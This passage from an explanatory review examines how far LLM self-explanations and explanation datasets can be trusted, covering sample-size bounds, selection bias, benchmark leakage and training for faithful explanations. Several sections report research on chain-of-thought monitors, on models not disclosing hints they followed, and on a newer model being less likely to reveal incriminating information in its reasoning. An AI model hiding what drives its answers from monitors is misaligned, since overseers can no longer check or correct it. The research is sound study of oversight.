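Even with honest models, an average gain in prediction accuracy doesn't show that a particular explanation is reliable. A rise of 10 points could mean that explanations corrected 10 predictions in 100 and spoiled none, or that they corrected 25 and spoiled 15. With GPT-5.2's explanations, observers still made wrong predictions about 18% of the time. A model's stated confidence helps somewhat in judging how useful its explanation is. Explanations raised prediction accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and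 by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence, but the high-confidence answers were not more likely to be correct.

Someone who needs to rely on an explanation can test it on that case. A doctor could change the patient's age in the question, then the blood pressure, then both, and see whether the model's answers match what the explanation predicts. A dataset could support some of these tests by storing the model's answers to several variants of each question. XplainLLM's records include only one prediction, for the original question, so readers can't use them to test whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour.

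## From a released sample to the model in use

Testing each explanation takes time, so most users would rather rely on tests someone else has already done. They would reason that because the explanations in a dataset were sound, they can rely on the model's next output for their own task.

Findings from a released sample apply to the model in use only if the user runs the same version of the model, with the same prompt and sampling settings, on the same kind of task. The dataset's creators must also have drawn their cases at random from tasks of that kind, and the model must not have been trained on those cases. Even then, the dataset can only provide a likely upper limit on how often the model fails, and the next output could be one of the failures.

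### How much a clean sample shows

Suppose a model's explanations mislead readers at a rate p. The chance that n random explanations include no misleading ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often set this chance to 5% to find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 random cases without a failure, it is 1%.

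| Random cases, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of a clean sample if 7% mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 23% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 0.07% |
| 300 | 1.0% | almost zero |

A rate of 7% is realistic, since GPT-5.2's explanations misled all five observers slightly more often than that in experiments by Mayne and colleagues. If a problem affects 7% of cases, a test of 20 cases, the number of questions in XplainLLM's prompting experiment, would miss it almost a quarter of the time.

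The bound applies to the average case. If 30 of the 300 cases are about children, a doctor who treats only children has 30 relevant cases, and the bound for them is about 10%. The cases also have to be independent. Six explanations for each of 50 questions provide less evidence than explanations for 300 different questions, because a model that misunderstands a question may explain it badly all six times.

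Hand-picked cases can't put a bound on how often a model misleads readers. A model that misled readers 70% of the time would still produce about 300 good explanations in 1,000 attempts, and a team could publish only those. XplainLLM's reviewers had bad explanations rewritten, which creates the same problem because readers can't tell how often the first attempts were faulty.

Selection can also distort results unintentionally. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, describe such a mistake in OpenAI's tests of whether a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. For each problem, they sampled the model 30 times with an added instruction or cue and 30 times without it, then kept the problems where the addition seemed to have an effect. Many of these apparent effects were due to chance. In one test, the monitor seemed to become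 less effective as the model's training progressed, but late in training the model hardly showed the behaviour. They now use some of the samples to choose the problems and the rest to measure the effect.

### Changes of version, prompt and task

Explanations can change considerably between versions of a model. In July 2026, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* applied Yanda Chen and colleagues' hint test to 30 models. GPT-5 fairly often disclosed the hints it followed, but the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely did. Outsiders can see only summaries of these models' reasoning, so part of the change may be in how the reasoning is summarized.

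OpenAI, which can read the full reasoning, found a similar change in its next model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. The overview also describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, so a new version can behave better while its reasoning becomes less informative.

The same model can explain its answers differently when the prompt changes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) found that instructions about length change which words an explanation mentions. When models mention more of the words that influenced their answers, they also mention more words that had no influence. Kalyvas and colleagues tested three ways of prompting models for edits that would reverse their own answers. In 12 of 20 comparisons, the edits succeeded most often when models wrote them in the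 same conversation as the answer.

Results for one task may not hold for another. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, models trained to follow instructions gave the most faithful explanations on ECQA. On e-SNLI, where the task is to compare sentences, models without this training did best by imitating human explanations. Someone who chose a model by its ECQA score could therefore pick the worse kind for comparing sentences.

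### Test questions in the training data

Leakage occurs when a model has access during a test to information it shouldn't have, for example because the test questions were in its training data. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from a set of school mathematics problems. If a model sees only "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age", it has very likely memorised the question.

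*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a stricter test. It gives four models a few solved examples and a new question, then lets them keep writing after they have answered. Some models went on to write other questions from the same test set, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, including a misspelling of "example", and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

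The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This adjustment may be too harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. But the researchers counted only exact copies, so they would have missed any questions the models had memorised in a different wording.

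Leakage can affect what a model reports about itself. In the same study, Kimi K3.1 Pro had to harmonise a melody, and when the researchers prompted it to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. An automatic judge found possible cases of this on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how much leakage raises scores, using 2,048 new programming tasks whose answers nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained two copies of each model, each on the answers to a different half of the tasks. Exposure to the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. The gain was almost the same when Singh reworded the tasks, so paraphrasing old test questions does little to reduce the effect of leakage.

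Developers may include test data in training text without meaning to. *Gaperon* (2025) found that some filters for selecting high-quality training text increase the proportion of test questions in it. Explanations could leak in the same way as answers. A model that had memorised ECQA could give an excellent explanation of an ECQA question by repeating what an annotator wrote, which would not show how it explains new questions.

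Dataset creators can keep some questions private or write new ones for each test, but outsiders can't check the private questions. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) proposes publishing test data in a form that people can use to evaluate models but that models can't learn from.

### Training on explanations

Developers also train models on explanations deliberately. In December 2025, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka tested whether this training makes a model's own explanations more faithful (*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*). They blanked out one word of a text at a time to find the word that most affected the model's answer. They built explanations around that word in three styles and trained two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on each style separately.

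The table shows how the larger model's explanations performed when the task was to judge whether short social media posts are positive or negative. Each percentage is the share of explanations that passed a test in which the researchers edited the post as the explanation indicated and checked whether the model's answer changed.

| Style | Explanation for "I hate waking up early" | Before training | After training |
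|---|---|---|---|
| Name the key word | "hate" | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Blank it out | "I [REDACTED] waking up early" | 11.0% | 20.4% |
| Replace it to reverse the answer | "I love waking up early" | 30.3% | 59.5% |

Scores rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style, but in nearly all of the combinations, most explanations still failed the test. Training in one style often helped with the others. For example, a model trained to name the key word also became better at replacing it.

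The gains carried over less well to other tasks. After training on social media posts, the larger model's score for naming key words rose by 7.2 percentage points on pairs of sentences and 4.4 points on news topics. The other two styles did not transfer reliably. Training also changed the models' answers. In Doi and colleagues' figures, accuracy on news topics fell from 81.5% to 59.7% in one case, although they report no significant loss of accuracy.

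*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, from June 2025, describes a larger dataset of over 85,000 answers and 428,000 explanations by two Llama models. For each explanation, the researchers compared the words that influenced it with the words that influenced the answer, much as CC-SHAP does. They then trained the models to prefer the most consistent of five explanations over the least consistent.

On ECQA, preference training raised the average correlation between the two sets of influences from 0.18 to 0.21 for the larger model. Training that model only to imitate the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.11. On new question sets, preference training raised the correlation by 10% to 14% relative to its starting value.

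However, the gains mostly disappeared when the researchers estimated the words' influence with a different method. Two such methods ranked the same explanation highest out of five only about 20% of the time, no better than chance. A model that learned to score well on one method had therefore not become more faithful in general. Consistency was also almost unrelated to whether an answer was correct, so a user can't rely on it to find wrong answers.

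Another difficulty is that the right explanation depends on the model. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) point out that "faithfulness is not a property of a dataset". An added word may change one model's answer but not another's, so they built separate data for each model.

Cheah and colleagues inserted words into questions and rewarded the model for mentioning a word only if that word had changed its answer. The correlation between a word's influence and its mention rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The training carried over only weakly to hints about someone's opinion for Llama, with a correlation of 0.18, and not at all for Qwen. The labels for which words changed an answer came from the models before training. Some of those words might have stopped changing the answer during training,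 and the researchers did not measure how often this happened.

Once a developer has trained a model on a set of explanations, the same set can't be used as an independent test. The model may have memorised the explanations, so its performance on them doesn't show how it will explain new cases, and the 3/n bound no longer applies. Testing on new questions solves only part of the problem. Doi and colleagues used new texts for testing, but they chose the key words for training by blanking out words and then graded two of the three styles in the same way. A model could learn to score well on this test without becoming better at explaining itself in other ways.

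A stronger test also changes the kind of influence. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models with six types of planted cue and tested them on six others. Training raised a monitor's score for detecting the influence of cues by 35 points, but improved predictions of the model's answers to more general follow-up questions by only 2 points. The gains did not extend to cues that argued against an answer, which would not have shown up in a test that used only cues in favour of one.

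### Rerunning published work

Publishing a sample risks leakage, but it also lets other researchers find mistakes. Anthropic had reported that several Claude models followed hints too rarely for hint tests to be useful. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* checked this claim, partly with prompts that Anthropic had released. Newer Claude models followed hints less often than older ones, but all 30 models in the study followed some incorrect hints.

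The researchers also improved on the original test by asking the questions again without hints and dropping those that the model sometimes got right, to avoid counting lucky switches to a correct hint. Models disclosed incorrect hints more often than correct ones by a median of 34 percentage points before this change and 19 points after it.

The researchers could not reproduce the original results for DeepSeek-R1. The model followed incorrect hints much less often than Yanda Chen and colleagues had reported, and nobody has explained why. It also seemed to disclose the hints more often, but this depended on which model was the judge. Claude Opus 4.8 found far more disclosures than the older Claude 3 Opus, whose figure was close to the original. The original paper did not include the judge's exact prompt, so the researchers wrote their own.

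The choice of judge can change which model looks more faithful. In Young's experiments, a Claude Sonnet judge put DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale more than 20 points ahead of Qwen3.5-27B, but a different classifier put Qwen slightly ahead.

### What a release needs

For outsiders to test the claims made for an explanation dataset, its creators would need to release:

- the exact version of every model, including those that wrote or graded the explanations
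- every prompt in full, including the judge's
- the sampling settings, the company that ran the model and the numerical precision it used
- the raw outputs, before anyone corrected or shortened them
- the failures, with the number of attempts and the rule for choosing which ones to publish
- a record of each intervention, with the original input, the change and both outputs
- the date of each label and any earlier versions, which would have let outsiders trace the label changes in FaithCoT-Bench

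Guan and colleagues released most of their test questions and the code for their main measure. They withheld some tests because of private or restricted data, and identified which ones. OpenAI added results for several older models to its earlier reports, so readers can compare versions on the same tests.

Full records matter most for closed models, which outsiders can use only through the company that owns them. Once the company withdraws a version, nobody else can rerun it. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model such as Llama-3-8B and still ask it new questions or alter its activations years later. XplainLLM involves both kinds. Outsiders with the trained weights and code could rerun the systems that gave the answers, but they couldn't regenerate the explanations if OpenAI withdrew the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that wrote them.

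Users may be unable to see a closed model's raw reasoning even while the model is available. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI's interface returned only summaries of its models' reasoning in May 2026, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models returned no reasoning text by default. Researchers can't use a dataset built from such outputs to check whether a summary left out a hint that appeared in the full reasoning.

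Rerunning an open-weight model may not reproduce the same text either. The researchers who repeated the hint test set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose the most probable word. Its outputs still varied widely, but two companies' copies of the model gave similar overall results. Outsiders should therefore compare failure rates over many cases rather than expect identical explanations.
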